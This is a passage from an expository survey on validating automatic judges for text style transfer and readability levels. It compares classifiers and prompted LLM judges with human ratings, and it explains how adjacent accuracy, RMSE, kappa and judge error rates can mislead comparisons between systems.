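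They tested the measure on Yelp with three systems and 244 texts per system, each rated by three people. The text-by-text correlation with people rose from 0.516 to 0.543 with one classifier and from 0.537 to 0.558 with another. These gains are smaller than the margins of error, and nearly all of them came from one system. Li and colleagues found a much higher correlation on Yelp, 0.991, but much of the gap is probably because they ranked systems rather than judging single texts. The studies also used different classifiers and rating questions.

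Most researchers either did not check their classifiers or relied on someone else's check. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 89 papers. Of these, 77 measured style automatically, using 23 different measures, and researchers had compared 14 of those measures with human ratings. Twenty-one papers had no human evaluation, and only five of the other 68 released their ratings, which others could have used to test new measures. No other paper in the review had adopted the measure by Mir and colleagues.

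Even the count of 14 is lenient, because Ostheimer and colleagues treated a measure as validated for every style-transfer task if someone had validated it for one. They knew of no research on whether validation carries over between tasks. The Amazon result suggests that it may not carry over even between two sets of reviews.

Later work reaches mixed conclusions. Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer*, extended the tests of formality measures to Brazilian Portuguese, French and Italian, and found several models that agreed well with people across languages. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, found that for systems that make toxic comments polite, the correlation between automatic and human scores was weak and depended on the type of system. The automatic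 measures also tended to be less reliable for better systems. If that pattern is general, a judge becomes less useful as systems improve, and checking it on older systems may overstate how well it agrees with people on newer ones.

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on the outputs of newer systems, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. The table gives the judges' correlations with human ratings of style.

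| Judge | English sentiment | Hindi sentiment | Bengali sentiment | English toxicity | Hindi toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, yes or no | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, yes or no | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, rating | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, yes or no | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating | 0.16 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

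GPT-4 agreed with people far better than the trained classifier in every column, even when it was also limited to yes or no. But Llama 3.1, a much smaller prompted judge, did worse than the classifier in every column, and its ratings were nearly useless. Prompting therefore doesn't guarantee better agreement, and a prompted judge needs the same check as a trained one. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried an earth mover's distance, which did worse than the classifier's yes-or-no answers in four of the five columns.

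### When a high correlation misleads

A judge whose scores correlate highly with people's ratings may still be measuring the wrong property. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, examined human ratings from earlier studies and found that ratings of different qualities were often correlated. In one dataset of simplified sentences, ratings of simplicity and fluency correlated at 0.83. A judge that measured fluency perfectly and ignored simplicity would therefore have looked like an excellent judge of simplicity.

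Pauli and colleagues studied this problem mainly for measures of whether a rewrite keeps the original content. Many researchers measure how similar the two texts are, which agrees reasonably well with people's judgments on existing datasets. Pauli and colleagues built 500 test examples in which similarity is a poor guide to whether the content was kept. Some rewrites changed the style a lot but kept the content, while others stayed close to the original wording but contained a factual error. In one example, the source sentence says that the president of China had lunch with the Brazilian president, and the faulty rewrite changes "president" to "first lady" for Brazil. On these examples, many of the similarity measures showed no correlation with people's judgments.

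An evaluator could test a CEFR judge in the same way, using texts that express hard ideas in short sentences and easy ideas in long ones. If the judge still agreed with teachers on those texts, that would be much stronger evidence that it measures difficulty and not just sentence length.

### Human disagreement as a ceiling

People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can agree with them. Suppose two people rate the same texts, their errors are independent and equally large, and their ratings correlate at *r*. A perfect judge would then correlate at √*r* with either of them. If *r* is 0.5, this ceiling is about 0.71. Averaging the ratings of three people like this cancels some of their errors and raises the ceiling to about 0.87. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore close to the maximum when measured against one unreliable rater, but well below it when measured against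 the average of several good ones.

In the results from Mukherjee and colleagues, GPT-4's scores for English sentiment had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, which would be impossible if those ratings were very noisy. The trained classifier was compared with the same ratings and had a correlation of 0.51, so noise in the ratings cannot explain most of its shortfall.

Evaluators can sometimes increase agreement between raters by changing the question. Mir and colleagues measured agreement with another form of kappa, Fleiss' kappa. When people rated how natural a text was on a scale, and the researchers then split the ratings into natural and unnatural, kappa was 0.17 or 0.31, depending on the cut-off. When people chose the more natural of two texts, kappa was 0.53. But asking people to compare the output with the original did not improve agreement about style.

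In some tasks, people do so poorly that their labels are of little use for checking a classifier. *On the interaction of automatic evaluation and task framing* (De Mattei, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) studied rewriting headlines from one Italian newspaper in the style of another. In an earlier experiment, three people identified which of the two papers real headlines came from only 57% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. A trained classifier had an F1 of about 0.80. Because the source of a real headline is known, these results show that the classifier did better than the people. But a generated headline has no true source, and people agreed no better on those, so nobody could check the classifier on the outputs it was meant to judge.

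How closely experts agree with each other limits how closely a classifier can be expected to agree with them. For CEFR levels, the Ace-CEFR passages, 198 of them written by language models, show this limit more clearly. Kogan and colleagues had at least two experts rate each passage independently, using a shared guideline. The quadratic weighted kappa between the two main raters was 0.89, and 8% of the labels were more than one level apart.

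The outside expert whom they compared with the models had the same qualifications and could consult the guideline and the training labels. Two simple baselines put the errors in perspective:

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the middle of the training labels | 2.37 |
| Linear model using only word and sentence length | 0.81 |
| Outside expert | 0.75 |
| PaLM 2-L, prompted with examples | 0.48 |
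| Trained BERT encoder | 0.37 |

The expert did slightly better than the linear model, but the difference is within the margin of error. The encoder beat the expert by much more than the margin of error, though the re-examination of labels favoured the models.

A model can beat an expert in this comparison because it learns to predict the average of several people's ratings, while the expert applies their own reading of the scale. In the expert's five worst errors, the rating was always too low. For example, they gave level 1 to "I have a nice garden with flowers, trees, and a small pond", which the panel had placed at 3.25. The panel's labels describe the level at which a learner could produce a text. The expert may have drifted towards rating how easy the texts are to understand, which would lower the ratings because understanding a sentence is usually easier than producing it.

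The panel's agreement suggests that the encoder could still improve substantially. A kappa of 0.89 on this scale implies an average squared difference of roughly 0.5 between the two raters. If their errors were independent, a perfect judge would have an error of about 0.13 against their average, compared with the encoder's 0.37. Kogan and colleagues achieved some of this improvement by combining the encoder with PaLM 2-L, which reduced the error from 0.36 to 0.33 on part of the test set.

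The TSAR check lacks two teachers' labels for the same texts, so we can't tell whether agreement on 61% to 65% of them is near the best possible or far below it.

### Disagreement between CEFR tools

If every automatic judge of CEFR levels gave about the same answer, the choice between them would matter less. Siripol, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the consistency of automated CEFR analyzers*, tested this on 20 descriptive texts from a language-learning website, which had labelled ten of them B1 and ten B2. Five tools assigned a level to each text. They work in different ways, and not all are trained classifiers: Text Inspector compares vocabulary with reference lists, for example, and ChatGPT 3.5 is a prompted judge. A sixth tool reported only what share of the words belonged to each level. On a scale where B1 is 3 and B2 is 4, the average levels were:

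| Tool | B1 texts | B2 texts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| Cathoven AI | 3.50 | 3.40 |
| Pearson's GSE Text Analyzer | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Road to Grammar | 4.70 | 4.25 |
| Text Inspector | 5.50 | 5.55 |

The tools' average ratings for the same ten B1 texts ranged from just above B1 to halfway between C1 and C2. The tools also disagreed about which texts were harder, so an evaluator could not correct for the differences by subtracting a constant. Only ChatGPT rated the B2 texts clearly higher than the B1 texts, and two tools rated them lower. ChatGPT and Cathoven rated one B2 text about cruise ships as B1, and Road to Grammar rated it as C2.

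Pearson's tool gave results that hardly varied for B2 texts, so Siripol and colleagues describe it as dependable at that level. But it also placed nearly all the B1 texts at B2, so its consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. The sample was small, most of the texts described places, and the website's labels had no independent check, so the study does not show which tool is best. Its results do mean that an average of B2 from one tool is not comparable with an average of B2 from another.

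## What does accepting one-level differences do to the results?

When the TSAR organisers compared their judge with three teachers, the judge's label matched the teacher's target for 61% to 65% of the texts and came within one level of it for all of them. Whether that is a mediocre result or a perfect one depends on whether a one-level difference counts as a mistake. Researchers commonly report three measures:

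- *Exact accuracy* is the share of texts whose judged level equals the reference or target level.
- *Adjacent accuracy* is the share of texts whose judged level is at most one level away from the reference or target level.
- *RMSE*, as before, is the square root of the average squared distance in levels.

Evaluators test a judge by comparing its labels with reference levels from people, and they test a system by comparing the judge's labels with the levels they requested.

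Suppose five texts are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 levels off. Exact accuracy is 40%, adjacent accuracy is 80%, and the RMSE is √(11 ÷ 5), or about 1.48. The text three levels off contributes 9 of the 11 in the sum of squared errors. If it were five levels off, the RMSE would rise to about 2.32 and the two accuracies would stay the same.

### The case for tolerance

Neighbouring levels are not sharply separated, so a one-level difference may reflect a close call. Ahlers and colleagues defend their use of adjacent accuracy by arguing that the boundaries between CEFR levels are partly subjective.

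Trained experts also differ by a level quite often. *Guidelines for Fine-grained Sentence-level Arabic Readability Annotation* (Habash, Taha-Thomure and colleagues, 2024) describes how five experienced educators independently labelled some of the same sentences for BAREC, an Arabic corpus with 19 levels from kindergarten to postgraduate reading. In the main phase, two annotators chose the same level 61.1% of the time and came within one level 74.4% of the time. For a sentence that translates as "Dad Dad", three annotators chose level 2 and two chose level 3. The group settled on 3 because the Arabic contains a first-person pronoun, which the guidelines place at that level. Treating a judge's answer of 2 as simply wrong would be harsh.

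Some disagreements are larger than one level. For "I feel tired and hungry", four annotators chose level 9 and one chose level 4. Accepting one-level differences covers only about a third of the disagreements on this scale.

The practice is older than language models. In educational testing, two people often score the same essay or open-ended answer. *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability* (Stemler, 2004) describes adjacent agreement, which counts scores within one level of each other as agreement, as a popular alternative to requiring identical scores. Training raters to agree exactly takes a lot of time, and exact agreement may not matter if the scores only feed into a total. But Stemler warns that adjacent agreement is inflated on short scales. With only four possible scores, he writes, agreement below 90% would be surprising.

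### How much it raises scores

Accepting one-level differences can have a large effect on the results, as the German study by Ahlers and colleagues shows. The first two columns below are their results, and the RMSE is calculated from their confusion matrices.

| Method | Exact accuracy | Adjacent accuracy | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 23.3% | 64.6% | 1.35 |
| German prompt with examples | 59.3% | 94.0% | 0.77 |
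| Probing classifier | 65.8% | 99.2% | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.7% | 100.0% | 0.48 |

The fine-tuned model mislabelled 35 of 150 texts, but every mistake was off by one level, so its adjacent accuracy is 100%. Ahlers and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands the range of proficiency well even when it errs. They also compare it with the 82% reached by an earlier study that merged the scale into three bands (A, B and C). The two figures are not comparable, because confusing A2 with B1 is an error on the three-band scale but counts as correct under adjacent accuracy.

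The 64.6% for the English prompt is less impressive than it looks. The test set had 25 texts at each level, and the model labelled 146 of the 150 as B1 or B2. Those two labels were enough to bring it within one level on every A2, B1 and B2 text and on 18 of the 25 C1 texts, but on none of the C2 texts.

Good judges score so close to the maximum on adjacent accuracy that their scores can barely differ. All five versions of the TSAR judge that Alva-Manchego and colleagues tested scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on both the validation and the test documents, a range of about four documents in the test set. The RMSE varied more, from 0.32 for the multilingual model to 0.50 for the model trained only on English documents. The multilingual model made no error larger than one level, so its RMSE means that it mislabelled 14 of the 140 documents. The English document model's figures are consistent with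 19 documents one level off and four documents two levels off.

### What guessing would score

Some of the increase from tolerance is pure chance. Suppose that a scale has *k* equally common levels and a judge guesses at random. There are *k*² equally likely combinations of true and guessed level. In *k* of them the guess is right, so the expected exact accuracy is *k* ÷ *k*², or 1/*k*. In another 2(*k* − 1) combinations the guess is one level off, because there are *k* − 1 pairs of neighbouring levels and either member can be the true one. The expected adjacent accuracy is therefore

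(*k* + 2(*k* − 1)) ÷ *k*² = (3*k* − 2) ÷ *k*²

For the six CEFR levels, this gives 16/36, or 44%, versus 17% for exact accuracy. The English prompt's 64.6% should therefore be compared with 44%.

Habash and colleagues also grouped their annotators' labels into seven, five and three broader levels, which makes it possible to compare agreement on the same sentences with the formula:

| Number of levels | Guessing: exact | Guessing: within one | Annotators: exact | Annotators: within one |
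|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 15% | 61.1% | 74.4% |
| 7 | 14% | 39% | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 52% | 75.2% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 33% | 78% | 80.0% | 97.3% |

Accepting one-level differences raises the annotators' agreement from 74.4% to 97.3% on the same labels. With three levels, only confusing the lowest with the highest counts as a mistake, so a judge that always assigned the middle level would score 100%, higher than the annotators' agreement with each other.

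Guessing also does worse at the ends of a scale, because an end level has only one neighbour and a middle level has two. A random guess on the CEFR comes within one level of a B1 text half of the time, but of an A1 text only a third of the time. Stemler observes that adjacent agreement among human raters is also almost always lower at the extremes. An overall figure can therefore be higher simply because the sample has few texts at the ends.

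Real levels are rarely equally common, and a judge that exploits this can beat random guessing without reading the texts. Always answering B1 for the 140 TSAR test documents would be exactly right for 33 (24%) and within one level for 91 (65%). The RMSE would be 1.60, about five times that of the best version of the judge.

The problem remains on a long scale. According to the sentence counts in *BAREC Shared Task 2025 on Arabic Readability Assessment* (Elmadani, Alhafni and colleagues, 2025), level 13 accounts for only 6% of the test sentences but lies between two common levels, 12 and 14. A judge that always answered 13 would be within one level 43% of the time, compared with 15% for random guessing if all levels were equally common. The constant answer with the highest adjacent accuracy can therefore be one that is rarely exactly right.

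### How tolerance can hide a lack of control

The same thing can happen when one evaluates a system. In the TSAR competition, half of the targets were A2 and half were B1. With an error-free judge, a system that ignored the target and always wrote at A2 would hit half of the targets and miss the other half by one level. Its adjacent accuracy would be 100%, its exact accuracy 50%, and its RMSE √0.5, or 0.71. A system that wrote B1 texts when asked for A2, and A2 texts when asked for B1, would also have an adjacent accuracy of 100%.

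In the table of competition results published by Alva-Manchego and colleagues, 17 of the 48 submissions have an RMSE above 0.71, so they would have scored better on that measure if the judge had labelled all their texts A2. Some of these systems may still have adjusted difficulty to the target, since a system whose texts are consistently too hard can have a high RMSE. But adjacent accuracy would not reliably separate them from a system with no control over difficulty.

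A third target level widens the loophole. Barayan and colleagues asked eight language models to simplify B2, C1 and C2 sentences to A1, A2 and B1, and used adjacent accuracy as one of their measures. Because A2 is next to both of the other targets, a system that always wrote at A2 would score 100%, with an exact accuracy of 33% and an RMSE of 0.82. GPT-4, the best model in the study, had an adjacent accuracy of 52%, well below that of a system with no control over the level. The study also reported an RMSE of 1.66 and a rank correlation of 0.18 between the target and judged levels, which together clearly show weak control.

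Disagreement between experts is a better reason to accept one-level differences when judging a single text than when judging a system's average, because random differences largely cancel in an average. If a system writes 100 A2 texts when asked for B1, the experts' labels will cluster around A2, but adjacent accuracy counts each A2 label as correct, so most of the shift is lost before the scores are averaged.

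### When the judge is also one level off

So far the examples have assumed an error-free judge. Suppose instead that the judge gives the right level 62% of the time, a level too high 19% of the time and a level too low 19% of the time. The errors do not depend on the system or the target, and the texts are far enough from the ends of the scale for errors in both directions. Two systems have the same true adjacent accuracy but differ in how often they hit the target:

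| True distance from target | System one | System two |
|---|---|---|
| On target | 50% | 20% |
| One level off | 30% | 60% |
| Two levels off | 20% | 20% |

The judge confirms an on-target text 62% of the time. It also places a text that is one level off on the target 19% of the time, when its error happens to cancel the system's. Measured exact accuracy is therefore:

- System one: 0.50 × 0.62 + 0.30 × 0.19 = 0.367, or 37%
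- System two: 0.20 × 0.62 + 0.60 × 0.19 = 0.238, or 24%

For adjacent accuracy, the judge's errors cannot hurt an on-target text, since it stays within one level whatever the judge does. A text that is one level off stays within tolerance unless the judge moves it further away, which leaves 81%. A text that is two levels off gets in 19% of the time:

- System one: 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.81 + 0.20 × 0.19 = 0.781, or 78%
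- System two: 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.81 + 0.20 × 0.19 = 0.724, or 72%

The results side by side, with the RMSE added, are:

| | System one: true | System one: measured | System two: true | System two: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 50% | 37% | 20% | 24% |
| Adjacent accuracy | 80% | 78% | 80% | 72% |
| RMSE | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.33 |

Accepting one-level differences removes much of the effect of the judge's errors, so the measured adjacent accuracies are fairly close to the true ones. But it also removes the real difference between the systems, one of which hits its target two and a half times as often as the other. Measured exact accuracy still shows that difference, but as 13 percentage points instead of 30.

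The small gap in measured adjacent accuracy is also misleading, because the true values are equal. The gap arises because system two has twice as many texts at the edge of the tolerated range, where the judge's errors can put them outside it. With 200 texts per system, the size of a complete TSAR submission, the 6-point gap would be only slightly larger than its standard error and easy to mistake for chance, while the 13-point gap in exact accuracy would be nearly three times its standard error.

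Mean squared error, the square of RMSE, works better here. If the judge's errors are independent of the system's and equally likely in both directions, they add the same amount to every system's score, in this example 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. The true values of 1.10 and 1.40 become 1.48 and 1.78, and the difference is still 0.30. An evaluator who knows the judge's error can subtract this amount.

The same calculation gives a lower limit on RMSE. With this judge, a system whose texts were all exactly on target would get an RMSE of √0.38, or 0.62, because the judge would mislabel 38% of them. The three TSAR teachers scored about the same. The competition's perfect scores, which a later section examines, would be practically impossible if the judge made such errors independently on the submitted texts.

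Accepting one-level differences helps less when errors mostly go in one direction. The teachers whom Barayan and colleagues recruited placed 80% of the GPT-4 sentences and 84% of the Llama 3 8B sentences within one level of the target, while the trained judge placed only 42% and 44% there. The gap was widest for Llama sentences written for A1, where the teachers accepted 67% and the judge 7%. There were only 15 of these sentences, but sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

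The judge seems to have erred in the other direction on the original sentences. Barayan and colleagues included a baseline that copied each source sentence unchanged, and its adjacent accuracy was 24%. According to the dataset's human labels, only B2 sentences with a B1 target could be within one level, and these made up 142 of the 1,203 sentence-target combinations, or 12%. So the judge must have rated some source sentences as easier than the experts did. Both errors make simplification look less effective than it was, and accepting one-level differences corrected neither.

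### Measures that count distance

The TSAR organisers calculated adjacent accuracy but left it out of their official ranking. Alva-Manchego and colleagues explain that it does not account for how far a text is from its target, whereas RMSE penalises distant misses more. They left out weighted F1 for a similar reason. Because RMSE squares each error, a two-level miss counts as much as four one-level misses, so the penalty grows faster with distance than the proportional increase they describe.

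*Quadratic weighted kappa* also squares the distances, but compares the result with what chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared distance ÷ mean squared distance expected by chance)

The expected distance is the average squared difference between every label in one list and every label in the other, regardless of which text they belong to. A judge that always gives the same answer gets a kappa of 0, because shuffling identical labels doesn't change the distance. For the German methods above, kappa is 0.45 for the English prompt, 0.90 for the German prompt with examples, 0.94 for probing and 0.96 for fine-tuning.

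*Rank correlation* depends only on the order of the texts. A judge that is always one level too high can have a perfect rank correlation, so it suits an evaluator who wants to know whether harder requests produce harder texts. Stemler calls this kind of agreement consistency, and calls agreement on the scores themselves consensus. If one rater is always two points stricter than another, their consensus is poor, but adding two points to the stricter rater's scores removes the difference.

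Each measure has a blind spot, which shows up in four imaginary systems with A2 and B1 targets in equal numbers and an error-free judge:

| System | Exact | Adjacent | RMSE | Kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes at A2 | 50% | 100% | 0.71 | 0 | undefined |
| Always one level too hard | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Swaps A2 and B1 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | −1 | −1 |
| On target 7 times in 8, otherwise two levels too hard | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

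Adjacent accuracy ranks the best of these systems last. RMSE gives that system the same score as the one that always writes at A2. It also gives the same score to the system whose text is consistently too hard and the one that reverses the order of the levels. Rank correlation gives a perfect score to a system that never hits a target level.

The English prompt in the German study is a real example of the last problem. It gave the right level for fewer than a quarter of the texts, but it mostly labelled the easier ones B1 and the harder ones B2. The rank correlation between its labels and the true levels is about 0.78.

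*Can LLMs Control Readability?* reports a summary measure with a similar limitation: it compares averages, which gives little information about how many individual essays hit their target. The paper used a BAREC judge to rate Arabic essays by GPT-4o, then averaged the judged levels for each CEFR target. With the best prompt, the pattern of these averages had a similarity of 0.99 (out of a maximum of 1) to the pattern in reference essays. But in the paper's wider comparison of linguistic features, the essays meant to be B1 had drifted towards B2.

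The meaning of "one level" also depends on the scale. On the 19-level Arabic scale, the reference essays averaged 7.6 at A1 and 9.3 at A2, 11.0 at B1 and 11.8 at B2, and 12.8 at C1 and 12.9 at C2. Accepting a one-level difference on this scale would therefore hide the average difference between B1 and B2, or between C1 and C2, but not the larger one between A1 and A2.

### Kappa on a 19-level scale

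The organisers of the BAREC competition ranked systems by quadratic weighted kappa. They preferred it to accuracy because it penalises larger errors more, whereas accuracy counts every prediction as either right or wrong. *mucAI at BAREC Shared Task 2025* (2025), which describes one of the leading entries, links this to the purpose of the scale, because a text far from a student's level does more harm than one that is slightly off. The winning team reached a kappa of 0.875 on single sentences.

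Elmadani and colleagues' comparison of training losses on the same corpus shows that adjacent accuracy can miss large differences between models even when there are 19 levels. Adjacent accuracy was similar for all three losses, at 68.1% with cross-entropy, 69.7% with ordinal log loss and 66.2% with regression, but the cross-entropy model was exactly right almost twice as often as the regression model. More than half of the regression model's predictions that counted as correct were one level off, compared with about a fifth of the cross-entropy model's.

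Kappa has its own weakness: it depends on how widely the true levels are spread. The judge from the earlier example, which is right 62% of the time, would have a kappa of about 0.95 on texts spread evenly over the six CEFR levels. On texts that are half A2 and half B1, its kappa would be about 0.57, because chance alone would already keep the labels close together. Stemler makes the same point about kappa in general and warns against comparing values between studies in which the levels are not equally common. Rank correlation also falls when most texts share one or two levels.

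Kappa can stay flat even when annotators agree more closely. In a pilot round, the BAREC annotators differed from one another by 1.69 levels on average and had a kappa of 0.793. By the last and largest part of the project, after training and discussion, the average difference had fallen to 0.80 levels and exact agreement had risen from 37.5% to 67.6%, but kappa was 0.788. Kappa did not rise, probably because the later batches contained a narrower range of levels. RMSE does not depend on the spread in this way, so it is easier to compare across samples, but it doesn't show what guessing would have scored.

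### What to report together

The most useful thing to publish is the full confusion matrix, with the target levels as its rows. Readers can calculate every measure in this section from it, including ones the researchers did not think of. A TSAR submission would need only two rows of six numbers. Ahlers and colleagues published such tables for their judges, and these show that the English prompt produced almost only two labels.

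A summary should report exact and adjacent accuracy together, because the difference between them is the share of texts that are exactly one level off. Each also needs a baseline, which is the highest score a system could get by always writing at the same level, given the same mix of target levels. If a system that always writes at A2 would get 100%, adjacent accuracy can't show that a system controls the level of its text, and researchers should either leave it out or choose targets further apart. With equal numbers of A1, B1 and C1 targets, a system that always writes at the same level would be within one level of at most two thirds of them.

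RMSE adds the size of the misses but not their direction, so it should come with the average signed error, which is positive when texts are too hard and negative when they are too easy. The two are related:

RMSE² = (average signed error)² + variance of the errors

If a system's text is always one level too hard, its signed errors average 1 with a variance of 0, and asking for the level below would correct them. No fixed adjustment to the request would help a system that always writes at A2, whose signed errors average −0.5 with a variance of 0.25.

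Researchers can check for control directly by comparing the average judged level for each target. In the TSAR setting, a system that follows its instructions should produce texts about one level higher when asked for B1 than when asked for A2. For a system that always writes at A2, the difference is zero. Random judge errors that are equally likely in both directions do not change the expected difference, and neither does a judge that is too strict by the same amount at both levels. Kappa or rank correlation can summarise the same information when the targets cover most of the scale, as long as researchers also report how many texts they had at each level.

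## Is a comparison fair when one judge scores every system?

Evaluators rarely know how much a judge's errors distort a system's score. A common defence is that this matters little when comparing systems, because the judge scores every output on the same scale, so any bias cancels. Any leaderboard with a single judge, such as the TSAR ranking, relies on some version of this argument, as does a researcher who uses one classifier to compare two prompts.

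The argument is sound for some kinds of error and wrong for others.

### The same error on every text

If a judge makes the same error on every text, the difference between two systems' average scores doesn't change. For example, if the judge rates every text as half a level more difficult than it is, two systems whose texts truly average 3.0 and 3.4 get averages of 3.5 and 3.9, and the difference is still 0.4.

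A judge's constant error does not cancel out of measures of how closely a system follows its target. Suppose a judge rates every text exactly one level too hard. System A hits its target 80% of the time and System B 20% of the time, and both are otherwise one level too easy. The judge's ratings give A an exact accuracy of 20% and B 80%, because the judge rates B's many overly easy texts as on target. RMSE also ranks the two systems in the wrong order. The difference between their average levels is still correct, at 0.6.

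The trained judge in the study by Barayan and colleagues seems to have rated generated sentences as harder than they were. With such a judge, a system that simplifies more than instructed can outscore one that simplifies as instructed.

### Equal error rates

A judge that only accepts or rejects texts cannot add a constant to each of them. It can have the same sensitivity and specificity on every system's texts, which is probably what most people mean when they call a judge equally biased towards all systems. The formula for the measured rate from the first section can be rearranged as

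measured rate = *p* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

The last term is the same for every system, so it drops out of a comparison:

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets is *Youden's J*, a statistic from medical testing. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a J of 0.6, so a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 6. Systems that truly succeed 60% and 50% of the time score 66% and 60%. The judge overrates the first by 6 points and the second by 10, so the bias does not cancel. The better system still ranks first, as it will whenever J is above zero.

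Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge as a "linear filter" that preserves differences between models but scales them down.

Attenuation makes real differences harder to detect. With 200 texts per system and a perfect judge, the 10-point difference would be about twice its standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance. With the imperfect judge, the expected difference of 6 points is only 1.25 times its standard error, and the evaluator would need about 2.6 times as many texts to reach the threshold. A researcher who finds no significant difference between two prompts may therefore have a weak judge rather than two equally good prompts.

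Collot and colleagues conclude that evaluators should choose judges by J, or by *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order. Ordinary accuracy can favour a different judge when the property is rare. They compared two judges of safety violations on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% contained a violation:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | J |
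|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Judge B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

Judge B is right more often, but only because it does better on the harmless responses, which make up most of the sample. Judge A preserves more of any true difference between systems. In 100,000 simulated comparisons of five systems, selecting one of three judges by balanced accuracy yielded the best judge for ranking the systems 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

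However, the advantage of a higher J can be smaller than it looks. Suppose two systems produce violations at true rates of 8% and 12%. Judge A would measure a difference of 2.4 points and Judge B 2.0 points. But Judge A also raises more false alarms, which add random variation to its totals. Relative to each judge's random variation, the two measured differences are almost the same size, so both judges would need about the same number of texts to detect that the systems differ.

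### Unequal error rates

The defence fails when a judge makes more mistakes, or different ones, on one system's texts than on another's. This is *system-dependent error*. Suppose the judge's specificity is still 0.70 on the first system's texts but 0.55 on the second's. The second system succeeds half of the time, so its measured rate is

0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.675

It scores 67.5% and overtakes the first system, which has 66%. The table shows what happens at other values, with a sensitivity of 0.9 throughout and true rates of 60% and 50%:

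| Specificity on system two's texts | System one's score | System two's score | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 66% | 52.5% | +13.5 |
| 0.70 (equal) | 66% | 60% | +6 |
| 0.58 | 66% | 66% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 66% | 67.5% | −1.5 |

A drop in specificity from 0.70 to 0.58 is enough to hide a 10-point difference completely. If the judge is instead more accurate on the weaker system's texts, it exaggerates the difference.

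The size of the distortion follows from each system's *signed error*, which is its measured rate minus its true rate:

signed error = (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) − (1 − sensitivity) × *p*

False acceptances raise a system's measured score, and false rejections lower it. The net error is +6 points for system one and +17.5 points for system two when the judge's specificity on system two's outputs is 0.55. System two is actually 10 points worse, but the judge's errors favour it by 11.5 points, so it scores 1.5 points higher.

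Scoring more texts doesn't remove this kind of error. In this example, with about 8,000 texts per system, the evaluator could expect the wrong ranking to reach statistical significance.

A good overall score for the judge would not reveal this problem either. An evaluator who pooled equal numbers of labelled texts from both systems would find a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.62 and an accuracy of 77%, and might well assume that these figures applied to each system.

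### Why error rates differ between systems

Systems differ in how often their texts have the features that a classifier relies on. If a CEFR judge regularly gives higher ratings to texts with technical terms, even explained ones like "primary hypersomnias", it will penalise a system that keeps and explains such terms, but not one that deletes them. Similarly, Perspective produces extra false alarms on comments that disclose the writer's race or ethnicity, so a chatbot that discusses these subjects more often than other chatbots could look more toxic than it is.

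Prompted judges can also favor systems that make the same mistakes they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines setups in which the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. If the judge and the evaluated model make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. Every judge in the study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, particularly those from the same developer or family, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This narrows the measured gap between weaker and stronger models and gives an advantage to models related to the judge.

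Judges also differ in their biases. A judge that prefers long answers will favor systems that write them. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), length bias in prompted judges varies by model family, so a remedy that works for one developer's models may not work for another's.

### Two comparisons that went wrong

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example of a reversed ranking. Two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam-style questions with known answers. Two larger models then judged whether each answer was correct. The figures below show how far Gemma was ahead of Qwen, in percentage points:

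| | True difference | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |

In biology, both judges scored Gemma, the better model, well below Qwen, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for each judge. The ranking was wrong because both judges had a lower J on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing. Gemma 4's J was 0.53 on Qwen's answers and 0.18 on Gemma's. Favouritism towards related models cannot explain this result, because Gemma 4 underrated the model from its own family.

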